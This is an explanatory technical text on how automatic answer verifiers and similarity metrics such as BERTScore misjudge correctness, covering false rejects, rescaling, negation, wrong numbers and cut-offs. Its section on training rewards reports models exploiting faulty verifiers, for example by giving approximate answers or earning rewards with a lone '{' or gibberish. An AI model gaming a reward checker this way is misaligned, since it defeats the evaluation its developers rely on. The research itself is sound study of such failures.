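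Xin measured false rejects without human or model verdicts by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or a final period. Any rejection was therefore a mistake. Four verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers they were supposed to handle. Two of the four were Math-Verify with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures under its default settings, so much of the problem should be easy to fix.

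These rates show that naming the verifier isn't enough to make a score reproducible, so evaluators should also report its version and settings. The rates don't measure how much a benchmark score would change, because real models add stray periods and line breaks less often than Xin's test did.

Error rates are easy to misread because studies divide by different totals. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of the correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones. In another, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The second verifier may not be much worse than the first, because its rate is a share of rejected answers rather than of correct ones. If 84 out of 100 answers are correct, and a verifier rejects 10 of those along with all 16 wrong ones,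 then 10 of the 26 rejected answers, or 38.5%, are correct, although the verifier rejected only 12% of the correct answers.

### How scoring exaggerated the cost of formatting

Unequal rates of false rejects can distort comparisons between output formats as well as between models. In their study of formatting, Lee and colleagues first scored MATH-500 answers with extraction rules and SymPy, which often missed correct answers inside the markup. When they had a language model, GPT-5.4-nano, compare the answers with the references instead, the average loss from formatting fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points, so the original scorer had caused about a third of the apparent loss.

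Their counts for ten models without constrained decoding show how uneven the problem was. The losses below are in percentage points, relative to free-form answers:

| Format | Correct answers missed by the rules, as a share of all answers | Loss according to the rules | Loss according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 3.3% | – | – |
| JSON | 4.4% | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| XML | 4.9% | 5.5 | 4.0 |
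| LaTeX | 5.8% | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Markdown | 10.5% | 8.4 | 1.2 |

Markdown looked like the most harmful of the four formats with the rules, but the least harmful with the language model. Writing separate extraction rules for each format might have reduced the errors, but some could have been more lenient than others, which would also have made the comparison unfair.

Some of the language model's verdicts are debatable. It accepted "864" when the reference was 864 square inches, and "10%" when the reference was 10. A strict examiner might reject the first for its missing unit, and the second is right only if the question asked for a percentage. The rules also wrongly accepted a few replies. In one case, the final answer was 1, but the rules marked the reply correct because the correct answer, −2, appeared earlier in it.

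### Using a verifier as a training reward

Developers also use verifiers to train models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several answers to each question, the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The model can then learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained models with verifiers that made deliberate errors, then measured accuracy on new problems with a correct verifier. The scores, in percent, were:

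| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common LaTeX command | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without that command | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the reference | 69.2 | 54.3 |

The false rejects mostly just slowed training, because the models learned to avoid the format that triggered them. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

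The loose tolerance did more damage. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, because the models' mistakes now fell within 10% of the reference. Almost every answer earned the same reward, so the reward did little to make the models more precise. Accepting errors on only one side of the reference produced fewer false accepts at the start but led to even worse results. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their wider review that the damage depends more on whether a model can learn to trigger an error than on how often the error occurs at first.

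False rejects can harm training, though. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with Math-Verify as the reward, and it averaged 55.0% on six benchmarks. When a small language model rechecked the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the average rose to 57.3%. A model can learn to drop a formatting command, but it can't easily avoid a false reject when the verifier rejects every form of the correct answer that the model is likely to write. But when the researchers did the second check with a version of the small model that they had trained for checking, Qwen learned to earn rewards by writing a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish.

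A tolerance that works well for testing can therefore be too loose for training. Taghavi and Bhavani used their scorer, with its tolerances of up to 15%, both to reward a model and to measure its improvement. If the model had learned to give approximate figures, that score wouldn't have revealed it, but rescoring the same answers with a much tighter tolerance would.

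## How BERTScore is computed

No parser can put an explanation like Norvane's "reason" field into a standard form, and exact match and token F1 score correct paraphrases too low. Many evaluators therefore use BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues introduced in *BERTScore* (2019) to give credit for similar words as well as identical ones. In one of their examples, the reference is "people like foreign cars". "Consumers prefer imported cars" has the right meaning, but BLEU and METEOR, two older scores that mostly count shared words and phrases, rate it below "people like visiting places abroad", which does not.

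### From word pieces to F1

BERTScore uses an *encoder*, a neural network that reads a text and produces an embedding for each part of it. The best-known encoder is BERT, which learned by filling in missing words. The calculation has five steps:

1. Split the reference and the answer into *word pieces*. Common words stay whole, but an unfamiliar name like "Norvane" might become "nor" and "vane".
2. Run each text through the encoder separately. A piece's embedding depends on the words around it, so "drill" gets one embedding in "cordless drill" and another in "fire drill".
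3. Calculate the cosine similarity between every piece of the reference and every piece of the answer.
4. For each piece, keep its highest similarity to any piece of the other text.
5. Average these best matches over the reference to get recall and over the answer to get precision, then combine the two into F1.

If the reference has *m* pieces with embeddings *r*₁ to *r*ₘ, and the answer has *n* pieces with embeddings *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, then

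recall = (1/*m*) × the sum over *i* of maxⱼ cosine(*r*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)

precision = (1/*n*) × the sum over *j* of maxᵢ cosine(*r*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)

F1 combines the two with the same formula as token F1.

Suppose the reference is "it raised prices" and the answer is "prices went up". With invented similarities, the table might look like this:

| Reference piece | prices | went | up | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
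| it | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| raised | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| prices | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| **Best match** | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | |

Recall is the mean of the last column, (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.75. Precision is the mean of the bottom row, (0.95 + 0.65 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.80. F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.75 / 1.55 = 0.77. Token F1 would be only 0.33, because the texts share one of their three words.

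"Prices" gets 0.95 instead of 1 because the words around it differ in the two texts. "Raised" is the best match for both "went" and "up", which BERTScore allows. Another metric, MoverScore, uses the best overall matching between the two texts, but when Zhang and colleagues used this matching in BERTScore, agreement with human ratings didn't consistently improve.

Extra material in an answer tends to lower precision, and missing material tends to lower recall. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translations, but the best choice depends on the task. When people rated how well shortened texts kept the original meaning, recall correlated with their ratings at 0.64 and precision at 0.36. Recall is risky for grading answers, though, because a model can add a false statement to a correct answer without lowering recall much.

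### Weighting rare words

In the example, the poor match for "it" lowers recall as much as a poor match for "prices" would. An optional weighting gives rare pieces more influence. If *M* is the number of reference texts in the test set and *k* is the number that contain a piece *w*, then

weight(*w*) = −log(*k* / *M*)

The program multiplies each best match by the weight of its piece, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. Suppose that out of 100 references, 50 contain "it", 5 contain "raised" and 10 contain "prices". With natural logarithms, the weights are 0.69, 3.00 and 2.30, and recall becomes

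(0.69 × 0.50 + 3.00 × 0.80 + 2.30 × 0.95) / (0.69 + 3.00 + 2.30) = 0.82

The real program also adds 1 to its counts so that it can handle pieces that appear in no reference.

Zhang and colleagues found that giving rare words more weight sometimes helped slightly with translations and sometimes didn't help at all. Their software leaves this weighting off by default. The software's download page, *bert-score* on PyPI, warns that the weights become unreliable when there are few references. Important words can also be common, such as "not", which usually gets a low weight as a result.

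### Rescaling against a baseline

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but most BERTScores fall in a small part of that range. The developers' note *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* gives 0.85 to 0.95 as the usual range for RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT and the default encoder for English. A raw score of 0.85 can therefore mean that two texts have almost nothing in common.

To make scores easier to read, the developers paired sentences at random from a large collection of text and averaged their BERTScores. This average is the baseline *b*, and

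rescaled score = (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

With *b* = 0.85, the results are:

| Raw score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 0.82 | −0.20 |

Rescaling can't change which of two answers scores higher as long as *b* is the same for both, because it subtracts the same number from each score and divides by the same positive number. With *b* = 0.85, every gap between scores becomes about 6.7 times as large, and a cut-off of 0.95 on raw scores accepts the same answers as a cut-off of about 0.67 on rescaled ones.

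In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a raw score of 0.97 for two sentences that differ only in whether a company's revenue rose by 2% or 20%. Rescaling lowers the score to 0.80, which looks less like a perfect match, but an answer with the wrong figure would still rank above every correct paraphrase with a raw score below 0.97.

### Settings that change the score

The name "BERTScore" covers many different calculations. Three software packages have these defaults for English:

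| Package | Encoder | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| bert-score | RoBERTa-large | off |
| gec-metrics | BERT-base | on |
| modern-bert-score | ModernBERT-base | off |

The last two rows come from gec-metrics' *gec_metrics.metrics.bertscore module* and modern-bert-score's *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*. Different encoders produce different embeddings, so each package scores the same pair of texts differently, even without rescaling.

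An encoder processes a text in a series of layers, each with its own embeddings, and the choice of layer also affects the score. For each model, Zhang and colleagues chose the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings of translations from 2016. That was layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large and layer 9 of 12 for BERT-base. Agreement dropped sharply in the final layers. A different layer may work better for grading answers.

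The encoder usually depends on the language being scored, which makes raw scores in different languages hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues report an average raw F1 of 0.867 for an English-to-German translation system and 0.943 for a German-to-English one. The rescaled scores are 0.656 and 0.664, which implies baselines of about 0.61 for German and 0.83 for English, so most of the raw gap came from the encoders. Rescaling doesn't make the two systems fully comparable, because it only aligns the scores of unrelated sentences and the encoders differ in other ways.

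According to the software's PyPI page, researchers should publish the code that it prints with each result. This code records the encoder, the layer, the weighting, the software versions and the rescaling. For example, "L17" stands for layer 17, and "no-idf" means that the weighting for rare words was off. In *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) tried to reproduce the published results of four scores of this kind. They had problems with all but BERTScore, for which their correlations were within about 0.003 of the published ones. The papers that introduced two rival scores had compared them with BERTScore but did not give all the settings used for it.

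Long answers need another check because, with BERT or RoBERTa, the software cuts off text after 510 tokens. A mistake near the end may therefore not affect the score.

### Sentence embeddings and BLEURT

*Sentence-embedding similarity* also uses cosines, but it compares one vector per text instead of one per word piece. This vector is often the average of the embeddings of all the pieces. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, found that averaging BERT's embeddings without further training works badly. Across seven datasets, the resulting similarities correlated with human ratings at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.61 for older embeddings that ignore context. Training the encoder on about a million sentence pairs, labelled by whether one sentence implied or contradicted the other, raised the correlation to 0.75.

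Comparing whole-text vectors is fast. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about five seconds this way, while running BERT on every possible pair would have taken 65 hours. This speed matters less for scoring, because each answer is compared only with its own reference. A single averaged vector also doesn't show where two texts differ, whereas an evaluator can look through BERTScore's table for pieces without a good match.

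To make BLEURT, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) trained BERT to read the reference and the answer together and predict the rating a person would give. They trained it first on 6.5 million altered versions of Wikipedia sentences, where one task was to predict BERTScore, and then on human ratings of translations. On translations from a 2017 competition, BLEURT's average correlation with human ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for BERTScore with RoBERTa. However, BLEURT needs human ratings for training, and Sellam and colleagues warn that a score trained on ratings of older systems may not work well on newer, better ones.

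### What the original tests measured

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore mainly by its agreement with human ratings of translations and image captions, using the outputs of 363 systems. Some of the results:

| Test | Measure | BLEU | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, whole systems | Pearson correlation | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Turkish to English, whole systems | Pearson correlation | 0.657 | 0.499 |
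| German to English, single translations | Kendall's tau | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Chinese to English, single translations | Kendall's tau | 0.178 | 0.264 |
| Image captions, whole systems | Pearson correlation | −0.019 | 0.322 |

A Pearson correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise together in a straight line. BERTScore usually beat BLEU. Turkish was an exception, but that comparison involved only five systems. For captions, recall did far better than F1, with a correlation of 0.888, which rose to 0.917 when rare words were given more weight.

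BERTScore agreed much less with people on single translations than on whole systems. Ignoring ties, a Kendall's tau of 0.550 means it put about 78% of pairs of translations in the same order as the human raters, and a tau of 0.264 means about 63%. A system's score averages many translations, so errors in both directions partly cancel out, which can't happen when an evaluator grades a single answer.

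The researchers also tested whether BERTScore could tell true paraphrases from false ones that used nearly the same words in a different order, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured the probability that a random true paraphrase scores higher than a random false one, where guessing would give 0.5. BERTScore's F1 reached 0.685, compared with 0.527 to 0.650 for older metrics, but it still scored the false paraphrase higher in nearly a third of comparisons.

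*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews how developers first tested 11 scores of this kind. It lists tests of BERTScore on translation, captioning and paraphrasing, but not on question answering.

### Why agreement on quality doesn't provide a cut-off

To turn BERTScore into a verdict, an evaluator has to choose a cut-off and accept every answer that reaches it, as *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) does. High agreement with human ratings doesn't guarantee that any cut-off will work. Suppose two questions each have a correct and a wrong answer, with these invented scores:

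| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.88 |

BERTScore ranks the answers to each question correctly, but any cut-off low enough to accept the correct answer to B also accepts the wrong answer to A. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, found a similar problem in real data. Two correct translations of the same sentence had an average rescaled score of 0.815 in one dataset and 0.587 in another. A cut-off of 0.7 would accept the average pair in the first dataset and reject the average pair in the second.

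A score can also correlate well with human ratings just by separating terrible outputs from good ones. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) tested this on English-to-German translations in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*. BERTScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.355 over all translations, but only 0.134 when they compared different translations of the same text, all without major errors. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since many good translations have nearly equal ratings, but it still matters because graders often have to separate a right answer from one that is nearly right.

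One wrong number can make an answer false, even though a long translation with the same mistake may still deserve a fairly high quality rating. An average BERTScore therefore doesn't estimate the share of correct answers. *Pass or Fail?* (2026) tested models on Greek exams. Every model's overall BERTScore was between 64% and 71%, while a language-model judge gave overall scores as far apart as 31% and 84%.

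Bulian, Buck and colleagues tested cut-offs in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022). People judged whether answers that exact match had rejected were at least as good as the references, and the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on a separate set of these judgments. BERTScore then agreed with people on 70.9% of the test answers, and token F1 agreed on 82.9%. Rejecting every answer would have given 54.7% agreement. The answers were short phrases from Wikipedia passages and the encoder was BERT-base, so longer answers or a newer encoder could give different results.

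A cut-off that works well on average can still have different error rates for different models. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022) found that BLEURT's error rates at a given cut-off depended on which translation system had produced the text. If the same happens with BERTScore, the unequal errors could reverse the ranking of two models, as they can with pattern matching.

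## Where BERTScore and embedding similarity misjudge correctness

Similarity scores work worst on answers that repeat most of the reference and change only the detail that makes them wrong, such as the reversed answer about Norvane Tools, which says "fell" instead of "rose".

### How one wrong word gets lost in the average

BERTScore averages the best match for every word piece, and by default each piece counts equally. Suppose two texts have *n* pieces each, all but one match perfectly, and the wrong piece has similarity *s* to the right one. Precision, recall and F1 are then all

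(*n* − 1 + *s*) / *n* = 1 − (1 − *s*) / *n*

The longer the answer, the less a wrong word lowers the score:

| Length of answer | Score if *s* = 0.8 | Score if *s* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pieces | 0.960 | 0.800 |
| 23 pieces | 0.991 | 0.957 |
| 100 pieces | 0.998 | 0.990 |

With one token per word, the 23-word reversed answer would score about 0.957 even if "rose" and "fell" had a similarity of 0. Their actual similarity is probably much higher, because opposites like these tend to appear in the same contexts.

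In practice the score would drop slightly further, because replacing "rose" also changes the context of all the other words. But the correct reworded answer loses far more, since few of its words appear in the reference, and those few appear in a different context. Its best matches would have to average above 0.991 for it to score higher.

Swapping two names can be even harder to detect. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The snake bites the tiger". "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" means the same thing, while "The tiger bites the snake" uses the same words as the original but describes a different event. BERTScore can match each word to the same word in the other sentence regardless of position, so the score can drop only if context changes the words' embeddings. Sentence embeddings that average all the token embeddings have the same weakness.

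### Tests on altered translations and news texts

Hanna and Bojar tested whether BERTScore gives a correct translation a higher score than a faulty one. Each test compared both translations with a separate reference translation.

On a small set of German sentences with known translation difficulties, BERTScore scored the correct translation above the faulty one 75.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. It was right every time for ambiguous words, since choosing the wrong meaning usually produces an obviously different word. For function words, it was right only 42.9% of the time. In one example of these, the reference was "You're crazy, aren't you?", the correct alternative was "You're crazy, right?", and the faulty one was "You're crazy, or?"

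A second dataset contained faulty machine translations, a person's corrected version of each one, and an independent human translation. Either correct text could serve as the reference, and the choice made a huge difference. BERTScore preferred the correct translation in these shares of cases, in percent:

| Error in the machine translation | Independent translation as reference | Corrected version as reference |
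|---|---|---|
| Wrong word order | 97.0 | 44.4 |
| Wrong choice of word | 98.2 | 46.2 |
| Missing words | 97.0 | 46.3 |
| Untranslated words | 100.0 | 72.7 |

When the reference was the corrected version of the faulty translation, the two shared most of their words, and BERTScore did no better than guessing on most types of error. BLEU did worse than BERTScore with either reference. BERTScore improves on counting shared phrases, but its success depends heavily on wrong texts being worded differently from the reference.

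Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022), in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, damaged news texts in several ways and compared the results with the originals. They used 2,000 texts for most scores and rescaled BERTScore. At the strongest level of damage, the average scores were:

| Change to the text | BERTScore | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | above 0.2 | almost 0 | above 0.4 |
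| Most words dropped | about 0 | about 0 | 0.14 |
| Ending repeated many times | 0 | about 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Negation added | 0.81–0.86 | 0.81–0.86 | 0.77 |

BERTScore dropped sharply when the text became nonsense but stayed high when its meaning was reversed. Giving more weight to rare words didn't help, as the weighted and unweighted versions both scored within the range for negation.

These numbers don't show how much a negation should lower the score, because Koch and colleagues had no human ratings to compare them with. Their negation tool was also experimental and may have negated only part of a long sentence. In one example, "he's a very complete player" became "he's not a very complete player", but the rest of the sentence still described him as quick and in great form. Someone rating the text's overall quality might deduct little for that change, but a grader checking whether he is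 a complete player would mark the answer wrong.

### Newer embedding models

Encoders have improved since these tests, but they can still misjudge negated sentences. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested nine recent sentence-embedding models on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase of it and its negation. Eight models gave the negation a higher similarity to the original than they gave the paraphrase, and one gave both 0.95.

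Cao then ran a larger test on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the models placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to the second sentence. For pairs rated between 0.8 and 1, the second sentence was closer in 77% of cases on average. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 52%. A correct answer that adds or omits some detail could easily fall into the 0.6 to 0.8 range.

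Some changes in meaning may be harder to detect than negation. Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, changed the meaning of English sentences in four ways, then tested whether 14 multilingual models rated a translation of the original as closer to the original or to the altered sentence. The tests covered more than 275 languages. On all three datasets, the models handled negation better than the other three changes, which were swapping who did what to whom, replacing a word with its opposite, and using a more general term, such as "bird" for "penguin". This suggests that when the correct answer is "revenue rose", the wrong answer "revenue fell" may be harder to catch than "revenue did not rise".

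Accuracy also fell by about 15–16% between single sentences and paragraphs in which the researchers had altered only one sentence. This would be consistent with surrounding text diluting an error. The models were fairly small, with under 600 million parameters, and many of the languages are rare, so the overall accuracy is weak evidence about grading in English. The comparisons between types of change and between text lengths are more useful here.

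In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested whether these models fail to represent the reversal or whether the wording outweighs it. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they paraphrase it. Comparing ordinary reversals with ordinary paraphrases therefore can't separate the effect of meaning from the effect of wording. To separate them, Frias wrote four versions of each text, two with the same meaning and two with the opposite meaning. In each pair, one version had similar wording and the other had different wording.

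When reversals kept close to the original wording and paraphrases were worded freely, every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder setup and task. When both overlapped with the original by a similar amount, the best two encoders did much better, scoring a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79–90% of the time. The encoder from the working system Frias was auditing stayed close to chance.

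So good encoders represent some of the difference in meaning, but a large difference in wording can hide it, and evaluators can't control the wording of the answers they grade. The test was small, with ten pairs of each kind per task. One language model generated the texts, and only one annotator labelled them.

### Wrong numbers

Numbers cause similar problems because an encoder processes them as pieces of text. In *FinNuE*, Huang and colleagues compared three sentences:

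- "Revenue increased by 3.56%."
- "Revenue increased by 4%."
- "Revenue increased by 40%."

The sentence with 4% scored 0.9764 against the one with 40% but only 0.9639 against the one with 3.56%, even though 3.56 is closer to 4. This is partly because the software splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56" but keeps "4" and "40" whole, so the sentence with 3.56% has two extra pieces to match. Huang and colleagues also point to the digit that 4 and 40 share, but the encoder receives the two numbers as separate vocabulary entries. A likelier reason is that 4 and 40 appear in similar sentences.

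To find out how common this is, the researchers took 9,227 sentences from social media, financial news and annual reports, and changed one number at a time. Some changes were random, such as raising or lowering a percentage by 10%, 25%, 50% or 100%. Others followed rules, such as adding a decimal place, shifting a date or turning 1,000 into 10,000. GPT-4o-mini filtered out sets with too many impossible dates or implausible values. BERTScore with BERT-base then got these results:

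| Test | Random changes | Rule-based changes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the original closer to the nearest number than to the farthest? | 92.1% correct | 83.1% correct |
| Are all the altered versions in the right order? | Kendall's tau 0.54 | Kendall's tau 0.34 |
| Which of two changes, in different sentences, is smaller? | 67.3% correct | 48.2% correct |

A version of BERT with extra training on financial documents did about equally well. If we ignore ties, the two values of tau mean that BERTScore ordered about 77% and 67% of pairs correctly.

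The comparisons within one sentence are the best evidence, and they show that BERTScore responds to the size of a number. It gets 92% of the easiest cases right, so Huang and colleagues' conclusion that it "largely ignores" magnitude is too strong.

The result across sentences is weaker evidence, even though it looks much worse given that guessing would score 50%. The researchers ranked changes by the raw difference between the numbers. A price change from $10 to $20 would therefore count as smaller than one from $5,000 to $5,100, even though the first price doubled and the second rose by 2%. The test also treats "15M" as 15, so rewriting 110 million as 0.11 billion would count as a change of almost 110, although the amount is the same. BERTScore may sometimes have failed this test by giving a sensible answer. Unit conversions such as "1 week" to "7 days" could also have distorted some of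 the rule-based results within sentences.

Ranking wrong numbers by size isn't enough for grading. The sentences with 4% and 40% score 0.9764 against each other, so a cut-off that accepts ordinary paraphrases will probably also accept 40% in place of 4%. A numeric field with a tolerance avoids this.

### How often real answers get the wrong verdict

The tests so far used deliberately difficult sentences. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* used real answers that five systems gave to 3,020 factual questions from Natural Questions. One system, FiD, searched Wikipedia and gave very short answers. The others were GPT-3.5, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat.

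The researchers put the question in front of both the reference and the answer, calculated BERTScore, and accepted every answer that scored at least 0.5. They chose this cut-off because it seemed natural, not because it worked best on graded answers. The false accepts and false rejects below follow from the precision and recall that the paper reports, and all columns except the length are percentages of answers:

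| System | Average length in tokens | Correct according to people | Correct according to BERTScore | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 49.7 | 79.9 | 64.8 | 9 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 39.9 | 78.8 | 74.5 | 10 | 14 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 41.9 | 73.0 | 71.9 | 13 | 14 |
| FiD | 4.8 | 68.9 | 82.5 | 19 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 18 | 13 |

People ranked Bing Chat first and FiD fourth, but BERTScore ranked FiD first and Bing Chat last. The paper also reports a second, different set of human scores, in which FiD is still fourth.

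False acceptances and false rejections each made up about 14% of BERTScore's verdicts overall, so they nearly cancel out in the average, but not for individual systems. BERTScore accepted about 62% of FiD's wrong answers and rejected about 30% of Bing Chat's correct ones.

Answer length probably explains much of this. For the question "where do the greasers live in the outsiders?", the reference answer was "Tulsa, Oklahoma". With the question in front, the reference has ten words, and a short wrong answer such as "Dallas, Texas" would share eight of them. Bing Chat gave a correct answer but also mentioned the 1960s and the poorer East Side of town, and those extra details lower precision.

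But length can't be the whole explanation, because the cut-off that was too lenient for FiD on the other dataset was too strict on TriviaQA. There, BERTScore accepted 56.8% of FiD's answers, while people had judged 81.5% correct, and it ranked FiD last instead of first.

On Natural Questions, simple string matching agreed with people on 80–90% of answers, compared with 68–76% for BERTScore. String matching here meant exact match for FiD and a search for the reference inside the other systems' longer answers. A better BERTScore cut-off might have narrowed the gap.

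In longer answers, an error can have almost no effect on the BERTScore. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to draw conclusions from medical studies, once with the real findings and once with negated ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average BERTScore was 0.855 with the real findings and 0.845 with the negated ones. For four of the six model setups, the conclusions from negated findings scored slightly higher. All the differences were within the margin of error. On the Greek exams in *Pass or Fail?*, a completely wrong mathematics answer scored 0.70, about the same as the models' overall scores.

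Some complaints about BERTScore rest on weaker evidence. *ReFACT* (2025) left it out of its main results because several models scored above 0.85 on correcting scientific errors, despite very low exact-match accuracy. If the researchers used RoBERTa-large without rescaling, 0.85 is at the bottom of the usual range, so it doesn't suggest that the answers were good. Exact match may also have rejected some correct answers. The comparison shows that the two scores disagree, but not how many wrong answers BERTScore would accept.

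### Why a stricter cut-off doesn't solve the problem

The obvious response to false accepts is to raise the cut-off, but this works only if correct answers score higher than wrong ones. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve around 0.92 and those of wrong answers follow one around 0.90, both with a standard deviation of 0.03. If half of all answers are correct, the results are:

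| Cut-off | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.93 | 37% | 16% | 61% |
| 0.96 | 9% | 2% | 53% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.91 to 0.96 removes nearly all false accepts, but it also rejects 91% of correct answers. No cut-off gets more than 63% of verdicts right, because the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlap so much, and rescaling the scores doesn't change that.

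When wrong answers score higher than correct ones, a stricter cut-off rejects the correct answers first. If the reversed answer about Norvane scores 0.99 and the reworded one scores 0.91, any cut-off between them accepts only the wrong answer. This can happen with real text. In Hanna and Bojar's data, sentences that still contained five grammatical errors had an average rescaled score of 0.812 against a correct version of the same sentence, while pairs of correct translations in another of their datasets averaged 0.587.

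Frias found that a working system meant to flag changes of meaning in rewritten instructions missed all 56 harmful changes. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", and the two instructions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. The system's cut-off was only 0.60, but raising it wouldn't have helped much because the scores for harmful changes (0.832 to 0.9997) overlapped with those for 15 faithful rewrites (0.869 to 0.993). The system did worst on changed quantities and on weakened obligations, such as "should" instead of "must".

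Frias also tested the default answer grader in LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for building applications with language models. The grader accepts answers with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Depending on the encoder, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers in Frias's small test set and accepted correct answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often.

The best encoders could tell reversals from paraphrases when the wording overlap was similar, but adjusting the cut-off for overlap did not work reliably on new texts. Frias tried a rule that combined cosine similarity with the share of words in common. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on faithful and on harmful rewrites, was 75.0% on one set of texts. On texts from a separate writing session, it fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The relationship between wording and meaning had changed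 with the writer, and it would probably also change from one language model to another.

### Selecting or training answers by similarity

A developer with several answers to each question might keep the one with the highest BERTScore, for example to build a training set. Among the three answers about Norvane, this would probably select the reversed answer or the one with the wrong number, because both copy the reference so closely.

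Using the score as a training reward could have a similar effect. With 23 pieces and a similarity of 0.8 between "rose" and "fell", correcting the direction raises the score by only 0.009. Copying the reference's style could raise it much more, so training would mostly reward style. None of the experiments above trained a model this way, but models trained on sums with a loose tolerance learned to give approximate answers.

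Another weakness of BLEURT is that a model trained to raise its score would lose little by repeating itself. In tests by Koch and colleagues, the score settled at 0.76 no matter how often the ending was repeated.

### Where similarity scores are still useful

Similarity scores solve part of the problem with exact match. In the error samples from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, unrecognized synonyms caused 4–7% of BERTScore's errors on Natural Questions, compared with 12–37% of string matching's errors. BERTScore can often separate correct paraphrases from wrong answers about something else entirely, as it did when Hanna and Bojar used an independent translation as the reference.

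hamel.dev's *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025) advises against these scores for most applications but recommends embeddings for search. A search for information about Norvane's revenue should return a report that says it fell as well as one that says it rose, since both are relevant. Grouping opposites together is useful there, while a grader needs to separate them. Cao points out that training an embedding model to pay more attention to negation may make it worse at search, and instead proposes giving extra weight to some of the numbers in an embedding only when negation matters.

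The average similarity between a model's answers can also measure how varied they are. If 20 answers to a request for story ideas all have nearly the same embedding, the model is probably repeating itself. This works less well for factual answers, because "revenue rose" and "revenue fell" would look like repetition.

The evidence for using these scores to compare whole systems is more mixed. *FinReasoning* (2026), which tests models on finding and correcting errors in financial reports, found a correlation of 0.86 between BERTScore and the scores from a language-model judge. That is high, but it doesn't show that either score is accurate. According to the review by Oliva and colleagues, automatic scores have been better at identifying poor systems than at telling average systems from good ones, though that finding came mainly from older word-overlap scores.

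Hanna and Bojar suggest that BERTScore may be better suited to comparing very different systems than similar ones. However, it ranked FiD and Bing Chat in the wrong order even though they differed greatly. Much of that difference was in the length of their answers. A coarse comparison is safer when the systems write in a similar style and the gap in quality is large.

Some evaluators keep the similarity score and add a separate check for factual errors. *Can MLLMs "Read" What is Missing?* (2026) tests models on reconstructing missing text in images. A language model checks each longer answer for serious mistakes, such as a wrong name or date, and an answer that fails loses most of its score. These yes-or-no checks agreed with human judges on 91 of 100 sampled answers. The similarity score is then needed only for what it measures best, the closeness of the wording.

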